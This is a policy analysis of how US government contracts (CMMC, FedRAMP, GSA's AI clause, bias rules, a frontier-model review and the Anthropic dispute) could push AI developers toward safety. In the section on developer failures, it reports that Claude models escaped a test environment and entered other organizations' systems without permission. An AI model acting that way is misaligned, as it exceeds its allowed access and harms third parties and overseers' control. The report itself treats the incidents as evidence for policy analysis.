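The department began phasing in CMMC on 10 November 2025, starting with self-assessments. The second phase would have introduced outside certification a year later, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026, before it began. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the official announcement, attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that it says were forcing innovative companies out of defense work, but it doesn't give the number of firms that left.

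Besides postponing the deadline, officials told contracting officers in a companion memo to remove the outside checks at Level 2 and the government checks at Level 3 from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity, according to Byte Back (2026). Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, but the department now relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections, so most suppliers are again attesting to their own compliance.

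The department asked industry how to reform the program, including how to make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of the more than 1,100 responses supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since they came from contractors who would have had to pay. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, argued more convincingly that the program relied too much on checks at a single point in time. A network can change a good deal in the three years between assessments, but a self-assessment has the same weakness unless contractors repeat it more often. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October. The pause was still in force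 at the hearing in November.

The pause is a rough test of additionality, because firms that wanted a certificate only to win contracts had a reason to stop. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that assesses contractors for CMMC, 78.2% of respondents already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification. The other 21.9% had delayed or greatly slowed their efforts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* presents this as a sign that firms value certification for its own sake, and 75% of respondents said it had value beyond contract eligibility.

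The 21.9% were clearly responding to the condition, but the firms that carried on may have been too. Some may have expected the department to bring certification back. Others had customers who still demanded it, since only 23.3% of the main contractors in the survey said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Firms already certified had nothing left to stop. So 21.9% is more likely to understate than overstate the share of these respondents acting because of the condition. They may not resemble other contractors, though, because firms that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most.

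### Cloud services

The government has had less trouble with outside checks on cloud services. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an outside auditor examines a cloud service and reports to both the provider and the government, which then decides whether to authorize it. Other agencies can rely on the same baseline instead of repeating the whole analysis.

Schoemaker compares FedRAMP and CMMC and finds that outside auditing is much more widely accepted under FedRAMP. The government needed far fewer audits under FedRAMP, and it kept the final decision, which avoids Kendall's objection. FedRAMP auditors also examine a single product, whereas CMMC assessors have to examine how a company handles information. But wide acceptance isn't evidence that providers became more secure, since those that sought authorization may already have had good security.

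FedRAMP also favors established providers, which have already paid for authorization. Their advantage extends beyond government customers to defense contractors, which need a provider with FedRAMP authorization or equivalent security if they store controlled information in the cloud. If a provider isn't on the official list, the contractor must review extensive evidence to establish that the provider's security is equivalent. Choosing a listed provider is much easier and, after the ILC settlement, safer.

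The Cyber AB itself bought a special government version of Microsoft's cloud, which it calls "extremely expensive". Authorized providers may be able to charge more because their customers have few alternatives, but a secure service may also cost more to run. To find out whether incumbents gained, researchers would have to compare the prices and federal sales of authorized services over time with those of rivals that applied later or gave up.

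Reform could lower the barrier. FedRAMP 20x, the newest version of the program, is meant to automate much of the checking, which should help smaller providers if it makes authorization cheaper. For now, The Cyber AB complains that the overlap between versions leaves contractors unsure which authorizations are valid, and this uncertainty gives them a reason to stay with a familiar supplier. The Cyber AB also suggests accepting commercial security certificates that many providers already hold. More providers could then compete, which would probably get the government better prices, but the condition would have less additionality because it would reward providers for something they had already done for private customers.

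FedRAMP began as White House guidance and soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, sees the same progression in CMMC and expects the testing of frontier AI models to follow it. She also argues that such frameworks outlast the administrations that create them. Three weeks after her article appeared, the department suspended the outside certification used to check compliance with CMMC, though the security requirements survived, as she would predict.

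### Accessible technology

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. A blind employee, for instance, should be able to fill in a form with software that reads the screen aloud. Tillipman credits the law with reshaping the commercial market without regulating it. Vendors had to document that their products conformed, and other large buyers began to ask for the same documents. Vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than separate federal and commercial versions.

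Her explanation is plausible, but she doesn't measure how accessible products were before and after. The spread of conformance documents is weak evidence, because vendors describing their own products have the same reasons to be generous as contractors assessing their own networks. Seventy percent of the surveyed defense suppliers claimed to comply, and a buyer who trusted those claims would have thought that security conditions had reshaped the industry. Other disability laws and private customers could also have pushed vendors to make their products more accessible, whatever the government bought.

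To test the claim, researchers would have to try products from before and after Section 508 with assistive technology and check vendors' conformance reports against the results. If the reports improved but the products were no more accessible, the law led vendors to comply only on paper.

Accessibility should be easier to verify than security because the buyer can test the product directly. An employee with a screen reader can find an unusable form in minutes, but using a contractor's website won't show whether its engineers share passwords. The agency loses this advantage if it files the vendor's report without trying the product.

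Vendors also have a stronger incentive to make a single product for everyone in accessibility than in security. Once a vendor has made its software accessible, every further copy is accessible at almost no extra cost. But Microsoft sells a separate cloud for government work, so it can meet the government's security conditions there without changing the service other customers get. AI safety practices differ in the same way. A dangerous-capability test covers a model wherever the developer sells it, while a secure server for government data protects only that data.

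## What government AI contracts now require

The standard terms in US government AI contracts mostly protect the government's data. Suppliers must guard the prompts and documents that officials put into a model, but the terms contain almost nothing about testing the model for dangerous capabilities or preventing theft of its weights.

The most important of these terms is GSA's clause 552.239-7001. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts through which federal, state and local agencies can buy at lower prices. GSA added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to the catalog in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. A term that GSA writes for the catalog can therefore apply to several frontier developers at once.

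### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. The draft would have required contractors to let the government use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the systems from refusing a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the developer. It would also have overridden any conflicting terms of service.

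Baker Botts (2026), a law firm, concluded that the draft's ban on refusals was aimed at what developers add around a trained model, such as standing instructions, filters and restrictions on use. The draft didn't require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A developer that had trained its model not to help with nerve agents could have kept that training, but an agency could have objected to a filter that blocked questions about them.

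Baker Botts also saw a contradiction in the draft. The draft required truthful answers, but developers often make a model refuse questions because it can't answer them reliably.

Suppliers had 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place in the catalog. Many objected, and GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft dropped both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful" license. Under it, the government could use a system only for the purposes in the contract and could expect only its commercially available features.

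Lawyers disagreed about whether the ban remained in June. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists a "no refusals" requirement among the terms that did. Pullin and colleagues are more convincing because they compare the two drafts term by term and cite the paragraph with the new license. The ban probably didn't return in the final version, since Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and MeriTalk both describe that version in detail without mentioning a ban.

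| | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Refusals under a supplier's own policies | Banned | Ban apparently removed | No ban reported |
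| Foreign AI systems | Banned | Use US systems as far as possible | Use US systems as far as possible |
| Security incidents to report | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a firm that handles government data | Incidents affecting the model that may affect government data |
| Firms the terms reach | Anyone who provides, runs or licenses the AI system | Firms in four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
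| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

A developer's own limits on use are still weak. The final clause overrides conflicting commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government can also suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed this only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. An agency that dislikes a model's refusal apparently can't order the developer to remove it, but it can stop using the model.

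Some contracts may not contain the clause yet. It applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and GSA plans to add it to the catalog in a later update, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. Developers deciding whether to spend money on compliance therefore can't be sure how long the requirements will last.

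### How close the clause comes to safety practices

Contractors may not use government data to train or improve their models unless the contract expressly allows it. They must keep the data separate from other customers' data, store it in agreed locations or in cloud services with FedRAMP authorization, and delete it when the contract ends. The March draft also restricted human access to the data and required suppliers to log and justify every exception. A developer could comply with these rules by running a separate service for its government customers, as Microsoft does with its government cloud.

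The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. A contractor must report a security incident within 72 hours if it affects the model and may compromise government data, then send daily updates until it resolves the problem. It must also report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. If criminals used the same model to break into a hospital, the developer would not normally have to report it to GSA, because no government data would be at risk.

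A cloud provider with FedRAMP authorization can often reuse reports it already files under other federal rules, as long as it sends them to the contracting officer at the same time. This avoids duplication, but it also means the clause requires the least new reporting from suppliers that already report the most.

The human oversight terms are meant to help officials supervise a system while they use it. The contractor must offer "commercially reasonable" ways to oversee the model, intervene in its work and trace what it did. For instance, if a model searches documents before it answers, the official must be able to see a summary of the steps it recorded, but the contractor doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. The March draft would have required more, including the reason for each choice of model and links to every source. Such a record could help a benefits officer catch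 a wrong answer, but it wouldn't show whether the model has dangerous capabilities.

The government's right to run its own tests is closer to a safety condition. According to Will, the government can run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. An agency could include a dangerous-capability test, but the clause doesn't require it to, nor does it require the developer to have run one before the sale.

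The March draft let the government keep its tests secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests, but also to work out what it must fix. The draft also limited the tests to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". If the final clause has the same limit, a good result would be weak evidence about a commercial version with different safeguards.

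Only one duty directly concerns the developer's own safety decisions. A contractor must notify the government within seven days of a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. This might discourage a developer from quietly loosening them. But the clause sets no minimum level of protection, so the duty affects only developers that already have guardrails to weaken.

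The flow-down terms set another limit. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another firm's model, which the company buys under standard online terms that it can't negotiate. The March draft would have made the company answer for the model developer's compliance with the entire clause. The final version requires it to pass terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the AI system.

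Nvidia, an AI chipmaker that had commented on the June draft, argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for a clause about data, but it can leave out the model's developer, whose safety practices matter most. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the flow-down terms presumably don't apply to the developer, which never receives any government data.

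### The bias rules

The government has gone further in its demands about political bias. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-22 on AI purchases in general. GSA used it to define an "American" AI system in the March draft. In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, telling agencies to write two principles into their contracts for large language models. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should put factual accuracy first and indicate uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that it should not slant its answers towards an ideology. M-26-04 implements President Trump's 2025 order against what he calls "woke AI".

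The Department of Defense turned M-26-04 into model contract language in October 2026. MeriTalk reports that suppliers may have to provide their acceptable use policies and documents explaining how their models work. For riskier systems, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. If the department notifies a contractor that a model's answer seems to violate the principles, the contractor has 15 business days to respond.

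Officials may therefore learn a lot about a developer's safety practices, but they ask in order to judge bias. A filter that blocks hateful content could count as a sensible safeguard or as evidence of ideological slant, depending on who reads the answer. The guidance also lets each part of the department adapt the language, so two offices could judge the same filter differently.

The bias rules use many of the enforcement tools that an administration would need for safety conditions such as outside audits or dangerous-capability tests. OMB treats compliance as "material to contract eligibility and payment", which Baker Botts thinks is meant to support claims under the False Claims Act. The Department of Energy tells its contracting officers to insert a bias clause in the relevant contracts, warns that violations may lead to termination, and extends the clause to subcontractors at every level.

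GSA has removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from its clause, along with the March draft's description of diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that contractors must still supply documents about those principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" can mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the final terms left less room for political misuse than the drafts, but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

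Vague terms like these may discourage some safety work. Baker Botts warned in March that a federal buyer might treat a developer's tests for discrimination, which some state laws increasingly require, as prohibited ideology. GSA's changes since then reduce the risk, but a cautious supplier might still not publish its test results.

### Voluntary access before release

A June 2026 executive order deals with dangerous capabilities much more directly. It requires officials to set up a classified process through which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask for this decision about a model they are still developing. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those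 partners.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory license for new models. An earlier version allowed 90 days of access, but the White House canceled the signing ceremony after technology leaders objected. Some feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Tillipman attributes the disclaimer to that dispute.

The government had already been testing frontier models for about two years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and its predecessor have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when CAISI said it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

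The label "covered" is a warning about what a model can do and doesn't show that its developer is careful. A developer could give the government 30 days of access, learn that its model is unusually good at breaking into networks, and release it without any new safeguards. Access is still useful because the government gets time to prepare and the developer may fix what the testers find. But a contract that required only participation would not oblige the developer to fix anything.

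### How voluntary could become compulsory

Tillipman argues that government purchasing can make the framework compulsory in practice, even though the order can't. The main developers already sell to the government and want to sell more, so they have a reason to agree to its requests. Within days of the signing, OpenAI promised to comply.

She describes three ways this could happen. The most visible is for Congress to pass a law requiring agencies to buy only models that have gone through the review, much as Section 508 requires them to buy accessible technology. The executive branch could act without Congress, through an OMB memorandum, a change to the purchasing rules or a temporary deviation from them like GSA's. The bias rules followed this path from an executive order to agency contracts, much as FedRAMP and CMMC had before them.

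The least visible way to encourage participation in the review requires no general rule. An agency could give bidders credit for taking part, or a contracting officer could consider participation when judging whether a supplier is responsible. A contractor that builds on someone else's model could demand that the developer take part. Few agencies can test a frontier model themselves, and none wants to choose one that later causes a serious cyber incident. An official may therefore prefer a model that the government has reviewed, even if the solicitation doesn't mention the review.

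Tillipman thinks credit in the evaluation is often more powerful at first than a pass-or-fail requirement, because it changes behavior before anyone announces a mandate. The credit was worth only $400,000 in the earlier example of a single contract, but a frontier developer may compete for many contracts. Across 50 of them, it would be worth $20 million, probably far more than it costs to give testers access.

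She bases her forecast on how earlier programs developed and doesn't point to an agency that already requires participation. The history of the GSA clause partly supports her, since GSA wrote terms for the whole catalog without a new law. But industry got the most intrusive terms removed within about three months, and developers would presumably fight an expensive safety condition just as hard.

A participation requirement might also change the behavior of very few firms. Five major developers had testing agreements before the order, so the requirement would mostly reward firms that already cooperated with government testers. The prospect of federal contracts may already have been part of their reason for cooperating.

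The benchmark's secrecy is another weakness. Developers can't see the threshold or demand an explanation, and the order gives them no right to challenge the result. Tillipman accepts that the test questions should be confidential, but she wants CAISI to publish the general method and accredit outside assessors, with the NSA contributing the classified details of the threat. Developers would then know roughly what to prepare for.

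### Making safety reviews a condition of sale

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in May 2026 that eligibility for federal contracts should depend on safety reviews. GSA's clause sets no such condition. An eligibility rule would be easier to see and challenge than a preference applied in scoring individual bids.

A central body would probably have to carry out the reviews, since few agencies could. That would raise Tillipman's concerns about central testing: an institution with early access to every frontier model is an obvious target for spies, and the developers it reviews may gain too much influence over it. Accrediting several outside assessors would spread those risks, but the shortage of CMMC assessors suggests there might not be enough at first.

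Like a participation requirement, such a rule might mostly reward developers that already let the government test their models. It would change developers' behavior more if it required something even they don't yet do, such as correcting serious problems before release, but then some developers might stop selling to the government.

What the review checks would also depend on the administration. One administration might fail a developer whose model helps too readily with dangerous requests, while another might object to the developer's refusals, as GSA did in its March draft.

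### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic prohibited the use of its models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* reports that, according to Anthropic's lawsuit, the Department of Defense wanted terms allowing the military "all lawful use" of the technology. To accept them, Anthropic would have had to give up both limits.

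Anthropic refused, and in March 2026, the same week GSA published its first draft, the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Baker Botts describes this as the first such designation of an American company. The government also ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and removed the company from GSA's catalog. Baker Botts sees the draft's license and ban on refusals as an attempt to make every AI supplier accept what Anthropic had rejected.

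Anthropic sued on 9 March in a federal court in California, which scheduled a hearing for 24 March on whether to suspend the designation. By 23 June a court had temporarily blocked both the designation and the ban, and litigation was continuing. The temporary block didn't settle whether the government had acted lawfully.

In June, within days of the order on frontier models, the government issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This also applies to contracts in which such a company is only a subcontractor, so a developer could lose business it does through other firms.

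The government has a serious case for its position. Elected officials and courts decide what the military may do, and a private company doesn't answer to voters. Commanders also need to know that a system will work when they need it, without waiting for a supplier to interpret its own policy. Mondaq's article on the June draft makes a similar point about refusals, that the government wants what it pays for without interference from a vendor's commercial or political worries.

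On the other side, a use can be lawful and still be unsafe. A model may not be reliable enough to choose targets, and its developer is likely to know its weaknesses better than the buyer does. The law may also permit surveillance that was impractical before AI. If a company won't supply a product for those purposes, the government can still look for another company that will.

The punishment is the weak point in the government's case. An ordinary buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms goes to a competitor, and the department could have done the same. It may have reason to go further if the supplier's model is embedded in other contractors' systems, because the model's limits could then disrupt work the department pays those contractors to do. But that would only justify keeping the model out of those systems, and civilian agencies had to stop using it too.

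The designation and the ban worked like a purchasing condition that favors developers without these limits. Those developers already comply and can take over the contracts Anthropic loses. Others can comply by dropping a limit. Suppose a developer expects to lose $5 million in other business if it drops a restriction on surveillance, because some customers and employees care about it. If keeping the restriction puts $20 million in profit from government contracts at risk, the developer has a financial reason to drop it.

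Tillipman writes that every other frontier developer saw the consequences of defying the government. She doesn't name one that changed its policies as a result, so it isn't clear how much developers have changed in response. Some changes would be almost impossible to detect, since a developer that decides not to adopt a limit has no reason to announce the decision.

NSPM-11 also covers more of a company's conduct than GSA's terms do. GSA's duties mostly apply only to the systems and data involved in a contract, whereas NSPM-11's "pattern of conduct" could include what a developer does in its other contracts, or perhaps its public policies. A government hoping to improve safety across a developer's business would want terms that cover the whole firm, but here that scope puts pressure on developers to give up their own restrictions.

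Whether contract conditions demand more safety or less depends partly on who governs. But the March ban on refusals lasted only about three months under the same administration because suppliers objected, and a court delayed the measures against Anthropic. A future administration that used contracts to demand more safety could also expect lobbying and lawsuits.

### California and the European Union

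California's governor ordered a vendor certification in the same month as GSA's first draft. The planned certification covers suppliers' safeguards against bias, so a developer could earn approval in California for work that a federal official might regard as ideological. Neither California's list of harms nor GSA's clause includes dangerous capabilities.

The EU has optional model contract clauses for public buyers of AI. They follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Act will bind suppliers of those systems with or without a contract, so the clauses will eventually add little. They can have more effect before the Act's requirements apply, or if a buyer uses them for a system that the Act doesn't treat as high-risk.

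Baker Botts noted that GSA's March draft could have made it impossible for suppliers to comply with both the draft and the AI Act, because the Act requires safeguards against harmful outputs that the draft would have prohibited as discretionary policies. The final clause removed most of that conflict by dropping the ban on refusals, but a contractor must still disclose whether anyone has modified its model to comply with a foreign government's requirements. Presumably, this includes adding a safeguard to comply with the AI Act.

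## Which AI developers already comply and what would move the rest

If a US agency required every AI supplier to publish a safety framework, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI could all bid without writing a new one, because each already has one. A safety framework is a developer's plan for testing its models for dangers and acting on the results. To change what these developers do, a condition would have to require more than that, at a cost their federal business can justify.

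### What developers do today

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, and seven experts used it to grade the companies on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not return the institute's survey, so their low scores may partly reflect missing answers. It is easier to establish whether a company has published a framework than what grade it deserves.

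The table combines the institute's findings with CAISI's agreements to test models before release. CAISI is the government's AI testing center, and the agreements are those it had by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). "State duty" means that California's statute on large models requires the company to report critical safety incidents.

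| Developer | Score | Published framework | CAISI testing agreement | Outside audit, June 2026 | Protection of weights | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Committed to, but reviewers found none | Own description | State duty; disclosed four testing incidents |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Outside tests, with payment from OpenAI | Own description | State duty; disclosed testing incidents |
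| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | No formal audit | Own plan, using RAND's security levels | State duty |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | None announced | No audit mechanism | Own description; releases some weights | State duty; disclosed a testing incident |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No audit body | Own description | State duty |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | None announced | Nothing to assess | Releases many models' weights | Shares little information |
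| Mistral | 0.33 | No | None announced | Nothing to assess | Releases many models' weights | Shares little information |

Most of these entries are promises or descriptions that the companies wrote themselves. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a description doesn't show that the protection works. Google DeepMind's entry is also only a plan, though the institute's reviewers gave it credit for using a scale of security levels from RAND, a research organization.

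Frameworks also differ in how much they bind the company. Few contain numerical thresholds. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal safety group, and the institute found that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. If the minimum requirement for eligibility were only a published framework, xAI and Anthropic would qualify equally.

A buyer can't learn from a testing agreement what the testers found or whether the developer fixed it. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after OpenAI's own staff had been using the model widely for some time. The new federal review of models' cyber capabilities is even harder to use as evidence. The White House plans to share the review's details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta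 and Nvidia met officials to discuss it, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards.

The clearest evidence of how developers behave comes from their failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. All three companies had published frameworks. The disclosures reflect well on the companies' reporting but poorly on their containment, and an agency that excluded bidders for disclosed incidents would give developers a reason not to disclose them.

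### What they have already promised

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor assesses it independently. A board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

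CNA (2026) reported that the companies and the administration's AI task force met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor long before anyone completes an audit.

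Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding." All five US developers have already promised to use an outside auditor, but a contract requiring one would add a penalty for breaking that promise. A company that dropped its auditor could lose the contract, and one that lied about it could face a False Claims Act case. How much difference the condition would make depends on how many of the five would otherwise break their promise, which nobody can know yet.

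State laws cover much of the rest. California's statute already requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. OpenAI has proposed a federal law built on these two and on Illinois's SB 315, and says the three have requirements in common. Khan (2026) analyzes the proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and finds the overlap less impressive. She points out that the state laws, the EU code and the CAISI agreements do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A contract could at least require suppliers to report in one format, which would help agencies compare them even if no developer became safer.

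The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers risk assessment, security and serious incidents. When the code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral signed, but a year later the Future of Life Institute found that it had no published safety framework. That isn't necessarily a breach, because signatories mainly have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A European buyer that required publication would be asking Mistral for something new.

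A condition that required a published framework, a description of weight security or reports of critical incidents to a state would therefore add almost nothing for the five US developers. Requiring a testing agreement with CAISI would add little for four of them, and only Meta would have to sign one.

An agency could base more demanding conditions on the institute's findings. No company had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. An agency could also require outside testing before a developer's own staff use a model widely. None of the five developers clearly does all of this now, so these conditions could change what they do.

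### What federal business is worth

Anthropic is the best case for measuring how much a developer has at stake in government contracts, because it has had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which carries a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The filing's figures for headcount and revenue per employee imply about $35 billion over the 12 months to September.

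| Anthropic | Amount | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Securities filing |
| Revenue, 12 months to September 2026 | About $35 billion | Calculated from the filing |
| Government contracts, per year | Under $350 million | The 1% limit applied to $35 billion |
| Operating profit on those contracts, per year | Under $30 million | Rough estimate from the second-quarter profit margin |
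| Pentagon contract in dispute | $200 million | Weak source; possibly a maximum rather than payments |

The government figure is an upper limit and could be far too high. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts total revenue for 2025 at $4.59 billion. If the 1% refers to that year, government contracts brought in less than $46 million. The $200 million comes from an unsigned web article, *Anthropic’s Pentagon Standoff Threatens IPO Momentum, Wall Street Warns* (2026). Large government contracts often state the most an agency may spend, and actual payments can be much lower.

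The profit estimate is the roughest. Anthropic made an operating profit of 8.4% of revenue in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. An extra sale is probably more profitable than the average one, since the cost of training a model doesn't rise with each new customer. If half the revenue from government contracts were profit, the contracts would bring in up to $175 million in profit a year.

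Current revenue may also understate how much developers want the government as a customer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1. They presumably hoped that officials would come to depend on the chatbots and pay full price later, so part of the reward for meeting a safety condition is the chance to make those later sales.

### Losses beyond the contract

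The dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use shows that a government can threaten a company's other business as well as its own purchases. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "material revenue losses" and says the government's actions could damage its reputation with customers, partners and investors. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it does identify separate ways the company could lose money.

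The first is sales to companies that work for the government. If customers responsible for 5% of Anthropic's revenue dropped Claude to protect their defense contracts, Anthropic would lose $1.75 billion a year, at least five times what it earns directly from government contracts. It is unclear whether 5% is realistic, but about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year, and losing 20 of them would cost Anthropic at least $200 million.

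Reputation with investors matters most to a company about to sell shares. Anthropic plans to sell about 801 million of its own shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Every dollar off the price would cost it about $800 million, four times the value of the disputed contract.

So far, Anthropic's total revenue does not show any such damage. It grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, while the dispute was still in court. That was slower than before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but revenue had more than doubled in the previous quarter, so growth would probably have slowed anyway. A court had also temporarily blocked the designation, which may have reassured customers.

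The government seems able to replace a supplier quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The department had an interest in making the switch look easy. If the claim is roughly right, other developers gained the work within a few months, and the government could also credibly threaten to exclude a developer that ignores a safety condition.

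Developers differ a lot in how much they depend on federal work. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so federal AI contracts are probably an even smaller part of their business. But xAI belongs to SpaceX, which told investors that its relationships with US agencies are critical to its business. xAI also has the lowest safety score of the five US developers. If a condition covered the whole firm, so that SpaceX could lose other federal work over xAI's practices, it would put the most pressure on the developer with the most to improve. Most of that pressure would be lost if the condition covered only AI contracts.

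### Which conditions would pay

Agencies buy from several AI developers at once rather than choosing a single winner, so a developer can decide whether to comply by comparing the cost with the federal profit it would otherwise lose. Developers do not publish what safety practices cost them, but rough limits on those costs are enough to separate cheap conditions from expensive ones.

A framework would probably cost less than $10 million, which would pay ten specialists $1 million each to work on it for a year. The five US developers would spend nothing new. Mistral could be the exception in Europe, where it seeks defense work by offering governments an alternative to foreign AI. A European defense ministry that required a published framework would probably get one from Mistral.

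The institute's reviewers say that Mistral's leaders play down the dangers of advanced AI, so the company might comply on paper without changing its practices. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, would stay out of the US market under any safety condition, because GSA's terms favor American systems.

An outside audit costs more. Khan writes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI and that there are roughly five frontier developers, which works out to about $20 million a year per developer. That budget would also cover writing standards and certifying assessors, so CAISI's evaluations alone should cost less. But private audits could cost more because auditors have to compete with AI companies for staff, and the developer's employees would spend time answering their questions. The $20 million figure is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

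Anthropic earned $20 million in less than three hours in the third quarter, but an audit at that price would use up at least two thirds of the $30 million or less that it may earn from government contracts. The condition would still be worth meeting, especially since the accord already commits the company to an auditor. For a developer that didn't value the accord or its customers' trust, the profit from federal contracts might only just cover the cost of the audit.

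Smaller developers are less likely to recoup the cost of an audit. If five equally strong bidders competed for one contract, each would have a one-in-five chance of winning, so a $20 million audit would pay for itself only if the winner could expect at least $100 million in total profit. A company with fewer models should need a cheaper audit, but Khan warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a startup about to become a frontier developer.

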